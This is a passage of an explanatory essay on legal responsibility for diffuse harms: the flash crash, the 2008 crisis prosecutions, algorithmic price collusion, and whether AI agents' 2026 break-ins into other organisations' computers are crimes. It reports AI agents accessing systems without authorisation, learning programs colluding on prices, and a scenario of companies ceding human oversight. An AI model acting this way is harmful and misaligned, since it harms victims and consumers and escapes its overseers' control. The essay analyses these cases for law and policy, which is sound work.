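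Without 6 May in the sample, the effect was even smaller and no longer statistically significant. In a second model, which covered the consequences over about two minutes, the effects were at most two hundredths of a basis point. The government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, had argued that imbalances of this kind affect prices. Aldrich and colleagues' estimate for the whole order book was similar to his in direction and size, but they disagreed with the conclusion that such a small effect could explain the crash.

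They also simulated a market with no spoofer. Two simulated high-frequency traders followed price movements, and a third participant represented everyone else. A run counted as a crash if the price moved by 5% within a minute. When everyone else had an 80% chance of making each move in the market, none of 100 runs crashed. At 50%, 53 did. Extra selling modelled on the fund's order raised the number of crashes from 0 to 2 at 80% and from 53 to 68 at 50%. In this model, reduced trading by everyone else mattered more than the extra selling. The fast traders' rules were designed so that a fall in price could cause further falls, so the simulation shows how a crash could happen without Sarao, but not that the 2010 crash did.

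Aldrich and colleagues concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that the trader's orders could have caused the crash. They added that even if his orders did trigger it, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that. They thought the fund's sale and the unsettled market were enough to explain the crash.

The regression measures only the average effect of brief changes in the order book, mostly on ordinary days. Large sell orders that stood for hours in a thinning market might have had a larger effect by persuading buyers to leave. The authors concede that some algorithms may have watched the deeper price levels, and that nobody can now disprove this. But Sarao cancelled the orders from his program at 2:40 New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall, so they could have contributed to it only through their earlier effects. He also used these tactics on many other days without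 anything comparable happening. The crash would probably have occurred without him, though the evidence is not conclusive.

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause, in which nobody appears to have broken a rule. From about 2:42:45, some trades made outside the exchanges reached the public price feed late. The rules required a warning label only after a delay of 90 seconds, so for three and a half minutes old prices were mixed with current ones as if they were live. Aldrich and colleagues counted the moments when reported prices for the largest S&P 500 fund differed by more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second, and found 878 on 6 May and no more than one on any other day in their sample. Algorithms may have stopped trading because of these inconsistent prices. The market turned upwards only after the late reports paused briefly, about 15 seconds after E-mini trading had resumed.

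The late reports could also have been a symptom of the frantic trading, but that question was left open. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause, as a passage quoted in The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* (2010) shows. If the delays did matter, the remedy was a stricter reporting rule for every firm.

### Crashes with other triggers

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped by about 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within about 15 minutes. Official investigators found no single cause. Kirilenko and colleagues thought that such events might be part of a "new normal" in automated markets. Sarao was still trading at the time, so the episode cannot show what his removal achieved. But the case against him concerned E-minis, not bonds, and the episode does show that a large automated market can swing sharply without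 a spoofer like him as the known trigger.

Later events come closer to testing whether such disruptions could happen without Sarao. American shares had another disorderly morning on 24 August 2015, four months after his arrest. Then, on 2 May 2022, more than five years after a court had banned him from trading, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered the order incorrectly. The bank's controls stopped part of the order, but its algorithm sold about $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. Several European indices briefly fell sharply that day, which was a public holiday in Britain. British regulators later fined Citigroup for its weak controls, with good reason, since better controls would have stopped the order.

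Three episodes in different markets are too few to establish whether sudden crashes became rarer after Sarao's arrest, but they do show that the triggers had little in common. The fund in 2010 was making a lawful hedge, the Citigroup trader made a data-entry error, and investigators could not isolate a trigger for the bond market's move. Banning one spoofer could not have prevented any of these. Aldrich and colleagues accepted that prosecuting manipulation has a place in regulation but worried that regulators would treat it as a substitute for changing how the markets work.

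## Was the 2008 financial crisis a crime or a shared mistake?

The flash crash lasted minutes and led to a well-known conviction. Millions of Americans lost their jobs or homes in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, yet prosecutors never convicted the head of a large Wall Street bank over it. Many people concluded that the guilty had escaped. Others think that homebuyers, lenders and investors all made the same mistake about house prices and there were few guilty people to catch.

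During the housing boom, lenders made many subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, and sold them to banks. The banks pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on the payments as mortgage-backed securities, then bundled the riskier claims from many pools into further securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Banks and funds bought these with borrowed money, much of which they had to repay within weeks or overnight. One fund at the investment bank Bear Stearns borrowed about $10 for every dollar its investors put in, according to *The Financial Crisis on Trial* (Sturc, 2021), so a 9% fall in the value of its holdings would have wiped the investors out. House prices began to fall in 2006, and defaults rose. Those lending to the banks and funds knew that some firms faced huge losses but not which ones, so they stopped renewing loans even to firms that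 might have been sound. Those firms had to sell similar securities at the same time, which pushed prices down and weakened everyone else who held them. By September 2008, investors were pulling their money out of a $62.5 billion money market fund that had put only 1.3% of its assets into the debt of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had failed.

### The case for a shared mistake

In the popular account of the crisis, insiders cheated outsiders. Brokers talked people into loans they could not repay, and bankers hid those loans inside complicated securities, collected their fees and left investors with the losses. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), by the Federal Reserve economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen, presents 12 facts against this account. It argues that borrowers and investors behaved sensibly given their belief that house prices would keep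 rising.

Many subprime loans had a low interest rate that rose after two years, and officials blamed these increases for the defaults. But of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84% owed the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, and only 12% owed more.

Investors also knew a good deal about what they were buying. Sellers told them which borrowers had stated an income without proving it, and reported every month on each loan in a pool. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers used such data to predict the losses on a pool of new subprime loans:

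| Yearly change in house prices | Probability, according to the analysts | Predicted loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of about 5% or more (three scenarios) | 80% | 1–6% |
| No growth | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall of 5% ("meltdown") | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood how much depended on house prices, but they were wrong about the probabilities they gave their scenarios, which imply an average loss of at most 7.3%. Prices then fell further than in the "meltdown" scenario, and by 2012 the expected loss on similar loans was about 22%. Even the middle scenario was optimistic, because house prices had grown by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

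The worst error concerned CDOs. Investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the top-rated mortgage securities that private firms issued in 2006, but on about 90% of the top-rated CDOs. Both types protected their top investors by making the holders of lower-rated claims absorb losses first. The analysts who assessed CDOs assumed from past data that claims on different mortgage pools would rarely fail together. Suppose a CDO contains 100 such claims, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top investors lose money only if at least 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in ten million. If the claims all depend on national house prices and fail together, the chance is 5%.

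Mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS had reported that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the kind of claims that went into CDOs, but the bank went on issuing and buying CDOs. Foote and colleagues suggest that people who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or that nobody listened to them. This would make it hard to prove a guilty mind, because the people who understood the risk worked separately from those who took it.

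The pattern of losses is also evidence against a swindle. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made subprime loans. The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages and made $15 billion by betting against them. His team had noticed that house prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their long-run trend. But a bank's losses don't clear its employees, since a trader can keep the bonus for a deal that later ruins the bank.

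*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) avoided this problem by studying what such employees did with their own homes. The researchers used the attendance list of the securitisation industry's largest conference in 2006 to select 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. For comparison, they chose 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. They used public records to trace everyone's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms, which also did well during the boom.

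If the managers had foreseen a crash, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more housing. Instead they increased their exposure, mainly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. The difference between them and the comparison groups was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Over the whole period, the managers did significantly worse on their property dealings than the comparison groups.

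Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing through those. Their sample also excludes top executives and offers little evidence of what anyone thought of subprime borrowers in particular. Even so, it is hard to explain why people who expected a national crash would have bought second homes just before it.

A short reply to Foote and colleagues, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objected that regulators remain to blame even if professional investors were wrong too. Regulators had let ordinary households bet several times their wealth in a market they had little chance of understanding. The Federal Reserve, which employed Foote and colleagues, was one of those regulators, so the theory of a shared mistake suited it. That does not make the theory wrong, but it can excuse people whose job was to check whether the shared belief was true.

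### Evidence of fraud

A banker can sincerely expect house prices to rise and still lie about a loan. In a study published in 2015, Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin looked for such lies by comparing what banks told investors about individual mortgages with the borrowers' credit records. They found false information about the borrower's stake in the home for 7–14% of loans, typically because the bank had not disclosed a second mortgage. If someone buys a $300,000 house with $240,000 from one lender and $60,000 from another, any fall in the price leaves them owing more than the house is worth. An investor who hears only about the larger loan will think the price can fall by 20% before that happens.

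The misreported loans defaulted about 70% more often than similar loans. Investors had paid no less for the pools containing them, which suggests they did not know about the misreporting. This weakens Foote and colleagues' argument that investors had plenty of information, because some of that information was false. But investors also bought loans whose sellers disclosed that nobody had checked the borrower's income, and this objection does not apply to those loans.

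John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas, later reviewed more than 80 papers and legal settlements between 11 banks and the US Justice Department, according to UT Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020). He concluded in *Ten Years of Evidence* (2021) that conflicts of interest, misreporting and fraud were "focal features of the financial crisis". DS News, a trade publication, reported that the review put misreporting at 48% of the loans that private firms turned into securities, a figure from work by Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana. They counted inflated valuations, false claims that the owner would live in the house, and undisclosed second mortgages, which helps explain why the figure is so high.

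If lenders misreported a share p of all loans, and those loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones, misreporting might have directly added roughly 0.7p/(1 + 0.7p) of all defaults. That is about 7% if p is 10%, and 25% if p is 48% and the same 70% applies. In either case, most defaults would have happened without misreporting, unless the fraud also had a large indirect effect on house prices.

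Griffin thinks fraud helped drive the boom and bust in house prices. Dubious lenders gave credit to people who could not afford it, those people bid up local prices, and the prices later collapsed. In a chart of California zip codes published by the American Economic Association, house prices fell by an average of 44.6% between 2007 and 2010 where fraudulent loans made up more than 15% of lending, and by 5.4% where they made up less than 3%. Still, lenders may have found it easiest to cheat in places where speculation was already driving prices up. The Association acknowledged that speculation and excess credit could have played a part, and a comparison of zip codes cannot easily separate their effects from those of fraud.

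Griffin's account also has a structural side. The manuscript version, *Ten Years of Evidence* (2020), reported that lenders who engaged in fraud gained market share, as did CDO managers who went along with what the banks wanted. The people who lied were still responsible for lying, but if these findings are right, competition rewarded dishonest firms and put pressure on honest ones, much as it rewards companies for giving up human oversight in Critch's story of the production web.

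### The official inquiry and its dissenters

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis. Its ten members reported in January 2011 and split along party lines. The six Democratic appointees found that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed weak regulation, reckless risk-taking by large financial firms, too much borrowing and a poorly prepared government. Sturc notes that they thought it "simplistic" to blame greed and hubris, but they also found a systemic breakdown in accountability and ethics.

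Three of the four Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, replied that the majority had focused too much on American failings. Housing bubbles had also grown in countries with different laws and lenders, such as Britain and Spain, and European banks had failed too. They stressed a worldwide credit bubble and financial firms' large bets on the same housing risk. Their comparison counts against the view that American mortgage fraud was the main cause, although foreign banks also lost money on American securities.

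Peter Wallison, the remaining Republican appointee, blamed the US government for pushing lenders to serve people who could not repay. Foote and colleagues' history of the mortgage market gives reason to doubt this. In the 1950s, government programmes backed almost half of all new mortgages and many veterans bought homes with little or no deposit, but no comparable disaster followed. Deposit sizes also changed little after 1994, when critics say a new government campaign for home ownership began to loosen lending.

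### Whom the authorities pursued

The authorities brought hundreds of cases, but few individuals went to trial. The table shows five cases that Sturc studied, plus the prosecutions of a trader and a small bank. Defendants in the civil cases faced fines or bans but not prison.

| Defendant | Accusation | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin, Bear Stearns | Misleading investors in two failing funds | Criminal | Acquitted, 2009 |
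| Bruce Bent and his son, Reserve Fund | Misleading investors during the run on their fund | Civil | Father not liable, son liable only for negligence, 2012 |
| Brian Stoker, Citigroup | Hiding the bank's role in a CDO and its bet against it | Civil | Not liable, 2012 |
| Fabrice Tourre, Goldman Sachs | Hiding a hedge fund's bet against a CDO it had helped design | Civil | Liable, 2013 |
| Rebecca Mairone, Countrywide | Passing off bad mortgages as good ones | Civil | Liable, 2013, but an appeals court reversed the judgment |
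| Kareem Serageldin, Credit Suisse | Hiding trading losses | Criminal | Pleaded guilty, 30 months in prison, 2013 |
| Abacus Federal Savings Bank | Selling mortgages based on false applications | Criminal | Acquitted, 2015 |

The case against the Bear Stearns managers looked strong. In April 2007, Tannin wrote from his personal email account that if a new internal analysis was right, the whole subprime market was "toast". A few days later, he and Cioffi gave investors an optimistic account of the funds. Cioffi had quietly moved $2 million of his own $6 million investment into another fund, and Tannin had told investors he was adding money when he was not.

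At the trial, however, the colleague who had produced the analysis testified that he had not seen it as a reason to close the funds. Bear Stearns had put in another $25 million after its managers discussed the results. The two defendants lost millions of dollars between them when the funds failed. The jury acquitted them after six hours. One juror noted that the entire market had crashed and told reporters, "You can't blame that on two people." The foreperson said the jury had deliberately ignored the state of the economy, so the jurors may have had different reasons.

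The jury cleared Stoker but attached a note urging regulators to keep investigating the industry. He had worked seven levels below Citigroup's chief executive, and about 60 people had received a draft of the document he was accused of leaving incomplete. The foreman said he would have liked to see some chief executives in jail or facing enormous fines. Another juror called Stoker a "fall guy". These jurors accepted there had been wrongdoing but thought the government had sued the wrong person.

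In contrast, the Countrywide jury heard from insiders who could describe a scheme from start to finish. The lender had replaced trained staff with junior employees and removed checks on new mortgages, even though its own tests showed that up to 41% of loans in the pilot programme were at high risk of not meeting the buyers' standards. Two managers testified that they had objected and that Mairone was more interested in speed.

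Sturc writes that nobody employed by a major financial institution went to prison for a crime arising from the crisis. Serageldin, who ran a trading business at Credit Suisse, is an exception, at least on a broad reading. He admitted conspiring to overstate the value of its mortgage securities after the market turned in 2007. The judge who sentenced him said a bad climate at the bank and many others had contributed to his conduct. He was covering up losses that had already occurred, so stopping him sooner would have exposed the losses earlier but not prevented them.

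Abacus was a small family-owned bank that served Chinese immigrants in New York. It was unrelated to the Goldman Sachs CDO of the same name. The bank had discovered a dishonest loan officer, dismissed him and reported the matter. Prosecutors in Manhattan nevertheless charged the bank and some of its employees in 2012 with a scheme to sell fraudulent mortgages to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys home loans. Few of those mortgages had defaulted, and the bank's loans had played no significant part in the crisis. A jury rejected every charge after a trial of several months.

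Large banks paid damages and fines instead. The Justice Department and the SEC recovered nearly $200 billion, according to Sturc. Bank of America agreed to the largest settlement, $16.65 billion in 2014, mostly over the conduct of Countrywide and the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which it had bought during the crisis. JPMorgan Chase had agreed to pay $13 billion the year before, partly over the conduct of Bear Stearns, which it had also bought during the crisis. The cost fell on the banks' shareholders, including people who had no connection with the firms when the misconduct took place.

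### Rakoff's case against the Justice Department

Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York who presided over Stoker's trial, thought the government's reasons for not prosecuting executives were weak. *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?* (Rakoff, 2014) takes no position on whether fraud caused the crisis. Rakoff wrote that if it had not, prosecuting executives would be the worst kind of scapegoating, but if fraud was an important cause, not punishing it was a serious failure of the justice system. He noted that the Commission had used variants of the word "fraud" 157 times. That count shows that the Commission took fraud seriously, but it doesn't measure how much of the crisis fraud caused.

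The Justice Department said it would be hard to prove that top executives intended to deceive anyone. Rakoff answered that a jury may infer knowledge from wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding learning the truth. Banks' reports of suspected mortgage fraud had risen twentyfold between 1998 and 2005. An executive who saw such reports might have asked why the bank's mortgage securities still received the highest ratings.

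Lanny Breuer, who led the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in 2013 that investigators had pursued every case as hard as they could. He thought people on Wall Street had believed that the market would not fall. The study of managers' homes supports his view of what they believed, at least for mid-level staff. But to prove fraud, prosecutors needed to show that an executive knew of false statements about the loans or had deliberately avoided finding out, regardless of what the executive thought about house prices. Rising reports of fraud by borrowers and brokers would have justified an investigation, but they did not prove that a particular executive knew about a particular false statement.

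Breuer also argued that the buyers were sophisticated and had not relied on what sellers told them. Rakoff replied that the government never has to prove reliance in a criminal fraud case, since otherwise a seller could freely lie to any expert. He was right about the law, but sophisticated victims can still make a case harder to win. Most of the investors who testified against the Bear Stearns managers were wealthy or professional, and Sturc thinks this was one reason the jury felt little sympathy for them.

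Another of the government's reasons for not prosecuting was that it might damage the economy. Attorney General Eric Holder told Congress that this made it difficult to charge some large banks, although he later said people had misunderstood him. Prosecution could destroy a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen went out of business after a conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. But as Rakoff pointed out, nobody had suggested that a large bank would collapse because one of its executives stood trial.

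Rakoff then offered his own explanations, which he called speculation:

- After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the FBI moved many of its financial fraud investigators to other work. By about 2007, only 120 agents were reviewing more than 50,000 reports of mortgage fraud, or over 400 reports each.
- Prosecutors in New York had promising insider-trading cases that would reach court sooner.
- The government had encouraged risky lending and later arranged bank mergers, so an executive could claim to have done what officials wanted.
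- Prosecutors had become used to charging companies instead of people. They often let a company investigate itself, pay a fine and promise to improve, while the employees responsible went free.

He did not believe that prosecutors went easy on bankers in the hope of getting jobs at the banks' law firms. He thought convicting a famous executive would do more for a prosecutor's career.

Sturc agrees that money was short. Congress authorised $165 million for the Justice Department's fraud work in 2010 and 2011 but provided only $54 million. But he puts more weight on the choice of cases, arguing that the government went after people whose funds had collapsed spectacularly in the panic when it should have concentrated on those who made bad loans or hid defects in securities. He also argues that banks had grown so large that senior executives were often far removed from the misconduct, which made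 their guilt harder to prove.

### What could convictions have changed?

The complaint that the government pursued too few people is persuasive. With so few investigators, it could not know how many executives had committed crimes, so the lack of charges is weak evidence of innocence. To show that more convictions were possible, critics would need emails or witnesses proving that senior people knew specific statements to investors were false. In civil cases in 2016 and 2017, the Justice Department accused several managing directors of knowingly misleading investors, but by then the time limit for most new cases had expired. Griffin told Brooks, in *Fraud Revealed as Key to Financial Crash*, that most of the evidence had emerged three to ten years after the crisis, and he called for longer time limits and more prison terms.

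The cases against Abacus and Stoker suggest that the government also chose some of the wrong defendants. A fair test would compare cases against people who made or sold bad mortgages with cases against people trying to save a fund during the panic. Sturc's five trials allow a rough comparison. The government won against Tourre and Mairone, who had helped sell bad investments, and mostly lost against the managers of collapsing funds. But five trials cannot settle the question, especially since Stoker had also helped create a CDO and the government later lost the Countrywide case on appeal.

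Punishing more of the right people after 2008 would have served justice but could not have prevented the crisis. Only earlier prosecutions could have, and there were grounds for them: an FBI official publicly warned of a "pervasive problem" with mortgage fraud in 2004. Their effect would have depended on how other lenders responded. If competitors had taken over a convicted lender's business and made similar loans, total risky lending would have hardly changed. But it could have dropped a good deal if the conviction had frightened them into checking borrowers' incomes. Researchers could test which response was more likely by comparing lending in areas that lost a large fraudulent lender early in the boom with lending in similar areas that did not.

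If the people who made the loans had been removed, others would probably have done much of the same lending, because investors were eager to buy even loans that openly lacked proof of income. Rakoff quotes a senior banker who said his firm had decided to "hold our nose" and buy such products to stay in business. The savings-and-loan scandal of the 1980s ended with hundreds of executives convicted, but fear of prison does not seem to have lasted long, since mortgage fraud spread again within 15 years of the scandal.

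A fall in house prices could have started a panic even without fraud. When technology shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, investors lost trillions of dollars, but there was no comparable run on the banks because banks and funds had not financed those shares with short-term loans on a similar scale. In 2008, the danger came from large losses at institutions whose lenders could withdraw their money within days. Fraud probably made the boom bigger and the losses worse, but more convictions would not have removed that danger.

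Reformers who believe the crisis was a swindle want lenders to keep a share of the loans they sell, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires for riskier mortgages. Foote and colleagues doubt that this would restrain lenders who expect rising house prices to cover any loss. Large banks, after all, kept enormous amounts of mortgage securities and CDOs before the crash. The economists would instead make the financial system better able to survive a fall in house prices, which is one purpose of the higher capital requirements that regulators later imposed on banks.

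## What can the law do when many hands cause a harm and nobody intends it?

The jurors who cleared Brian Stoker thought somebody at Citigroup deserved punishment, but not him. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results. Thompson was dissatisfied with the two usual answers, because blaming the person at the top can punish someone who had little to do with the decision, and blaming the whole organisation lets each member escape. He preferred to ask what each official did and knew, and he did not accept "someone else would have done it" as a general excuse.

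Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors contributed, but so did poor testing and the manufacturer's decision to rely on software for safety where earlier models had used hardware. Nissenbaum thought it was also harder to hold anyone accountable because people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and because companies sell software while refusing liability for it.

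Machines that learn may add another difficulty. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict and change its behavior. A machine that keeps learning in use can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

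One reply is that people can be responsible for using a machine they know to be unpredictable. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, though he was not sure the comparison was entirely fair. The comparison works best for one dangerous system with one owner. In Critch's production web, each company delegates a little more to software that has worked well so far, and the danger arises because all of them do it.

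### Proving a guilty mind

Most crimes require a prohibited act and a guilty mind. A law-firm article on Mondaq explains that ordinary criminal statutes usually require the defendant to have acted knowingly, meaning they were aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. For some crimes, recklessness is enough, which means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Even this can be hard to prove. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives had known about the flaw and put costs first, but the jury acquitted the company.

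A structural loss of control would be harder to prosecute. No statute forbids a company to contribute to a general decline in human influence, so there might be no prohibited act. Even if a legislature created such an offence, it would be difficult to apply. In Critch's story, the boards' own AI systems have warned them, so they may meet the knowledge requirement for recklessness. But recklessness also depends on how much risk the defendant takes, and each board adds very little to the total.

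Intent can be impossible to prove even when insiders describe the misconduct in court, as they did in the Countrywide case. The government sued under a civil statute that allows penalties for fraud affecting banks, so it only had to show that fraud was more likely than not. After the government won at trial, Judge Rakoff imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on Countrywide's owner, Bank of America, and $1 million on Rebecca Mairone. An appeals court threw out both penalties in May 2016.

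Countrywide had promised the government-backed companies that bought its mortgages that the loans would be of investment quality. The appeals court held that breaking such a promise, even deliberately, is only a breach of contract unless the seller already intended to break it when making it. The government had not proved that anyone had this intent, because its evidence concerned the people who later ran the fast-track lending programme, not those who agreed to the contracts. Under this rule, if one employee makes an honest promise and a colleague later breaks it, neither has committed fraud, though the buyer may lose as much money as if they had.

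The government might have won if it had proved separate lies about the loans at the time of sale. The ruling therefore shows how the division of labour in a company can defeat a charge of fraud, but it leaves open whether anyone at Countrywide lied.

### Causation when the harm would have happened anyway

When a crime is defined by its result, a prosecutor must usually show that the result would not have happened without the defendant's act. The US Supreme Court applied this test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to a man who died after taking it along with other drugs. Experts could not say that the man would have lived without the heroin, so the Court overturned Burrage's conviction for supplying a drug that caused a death, though he was still guilty of selling the heroin.

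The test fails when more participants contribute than are needed to cause the harm. Suppose that people lose control of a market once 60 of its 100 companies give up human oversight, and that 90 companies do so. If any one of them had kept its oversight, 89 would still have given it up. The test therefore clears each of the 90 companies, although together they caused the loss of control.

Legal theorists have a better test of causation for such cases. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), Richard Wright argued that an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Any one of the 90 companies, together with 59 of the others, is just enough to cause the loss of control. Without that company, the other 59 would not be enough, so it counts as a cause. All 90 companies are therefore causes under this test, but it gives a court no way to decide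 which of them deserve punishment.

Prosecutors can avoid having to prove that a defendant caused or intended the wider harm by charging conduct that is illegal regardless of its consequences. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, so prosecutors didn't have to prove in court that he caused the flash crash. This approach works only if a law already prohibits the conduct, and a conviction is weak evidence about what caused the wider harm.

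### Prices that rise without an agreement

Conspiracy law is meant for wrongdoing by groups, but according to Mondaq, a prosecutor must show that the defendant knowingly joined an agreement to break the law and specifically intended the crime to happen. Someone can be liable for aiding a crime without any agreement, but only if they deliberately act to help it succeed. Companies that merely react to their competitors meet neither condition.

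Competition lawyers have long known about this gap. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. If two petrol stations on the same road keep their prices high because each expects the other to match any cut, their customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel. But if the owners never made an agreement, they have not broken this rule. Economists call this tacit collusion. It has been difficult to sustain, especially with more than a few sellers, but pricing software may make it easier.

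*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would find their way to high prices without instructions to do so. In the main simulation, two programs each sold a product and chose between 15 prices in every round. Each program kept a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run profit from charging price a when s was the pair of prices in the previous round. After each round it updated one entry:

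Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices and a′ is a price the program could charge next. The number α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profits. With 225 possible pairs of prices and 15 possible next prices for each, the table has 3,375 entries. The programs tried prices at random at first and gradually relied more on what they had learned. They could not send each other messages.

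The researchers measured collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the programs obtained:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0% under full competition and 100% if the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist would. It averaged about 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. For example, if a seller would earn $100 under full competition and $200 in a perfect cartel, two programs would earn about $185 each.

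High prices alone might have meant that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. The threat of such a response keeps a cartel together, and the programs had learned to respond this way by trial and error.

A prosecutor would find no promise or message between the sellers, and no instruction to collude. But the result may not carry over to real markets, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year, and demand would change during that time. Companies could train their software in simulations first, but the simulated competitors might behave differently from the real ones.

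*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some real-market evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software was widely available by 2017. The researchers did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Profit margins did not rise at stations without a nearby competitor. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. A 2020 draft put that increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after adoption, which would fit programs that slowly learn not to compete. However, the results depend on the inferred adoption, and they cannot show what the programs learned.

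The US government's main case about pricing software fits existing law more easily because people knowingly shared data. In August 2024, the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, and that RealPage used it to advise the landlords' competitors. The landlords' arrangements with RealPage could count as agreements even if the landlords had never spoken to one another.

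In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. The software would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage also accepted a monitor but admitted no wrongdoing. But in August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs in a case about Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not shown that the hotels pooled confidential data through the software, and the court did not regard the separate licences as agreements that restrained trade.

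Two states changed their laws in late 2025. New York prohibited landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from several of them, so it is no longer necessary to prove that the landlords made a deal. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software in any industry. It forbids companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also lets plaintiffs begin a lawsuit without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

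These laws are useful against future cases like RealPage, but they would not cover the sellers in Calvano's simulation. Both laws concern software that several companies share, whereas each simulated seller ran its own program and learned from public prices. A legislature could ban high prices that arise this way, but a judge would then have to decide what the competitive price should have been, which antitrust courts have generally avoided doing.

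### Are the AI intrusions of 2026 a crime?

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These intrusions are a more conventional problem than tacit collusion because they have identifiable victims and investigators can trace the agents to the companies that ran them, but the guilty mind is again missing.

The most relevant US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids people to access computers without authorisation. At a Senate hearing in September, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that the reports about OpenAI's agents would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not look to a CFAA charge under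 the present law. Under the department's guidance, prosecutors should be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised.

Other former officials are also divided, according to the Los Angeles Times. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. If such a company's agent caused substantial damage, he said, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins. He doubted a court would attribute an agent's apparent intentions to its developer.

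One offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers reckless damage to a computer, but only by someone who accessed it intentionally. A company that carelessly tests an agent may be reckless about both the access and the damage, in which case prosecutors could not use this offence against it.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argued that companies can no longer claim ignorance. The first company to have such an incident might have been surprised, but after the second, third or fourth, everyone knew what the agents could do. His argument gets stronger as companies run more tests. If one test in 1,000 leads to a break-in, a company that runs 10,000 similar tests can expect about ten, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99% if the tests are independent.

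But courts do not usually treat this kind of statistical certainty as knowledge of a particular crime. A construction company that builds hundreds of towers may be almost certain that a worker will die on one of them, but no prosecutor would charge it with knowingly killing him on that basis. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons defended the distinction between knowing that an activity will harm somebody and knowing that an act will harm a particular person. Bailey and Raj therefore seem to have the better argument under the present CFAA, at least without evidence that someone at a company saw an intrusion in progress and let it continue.

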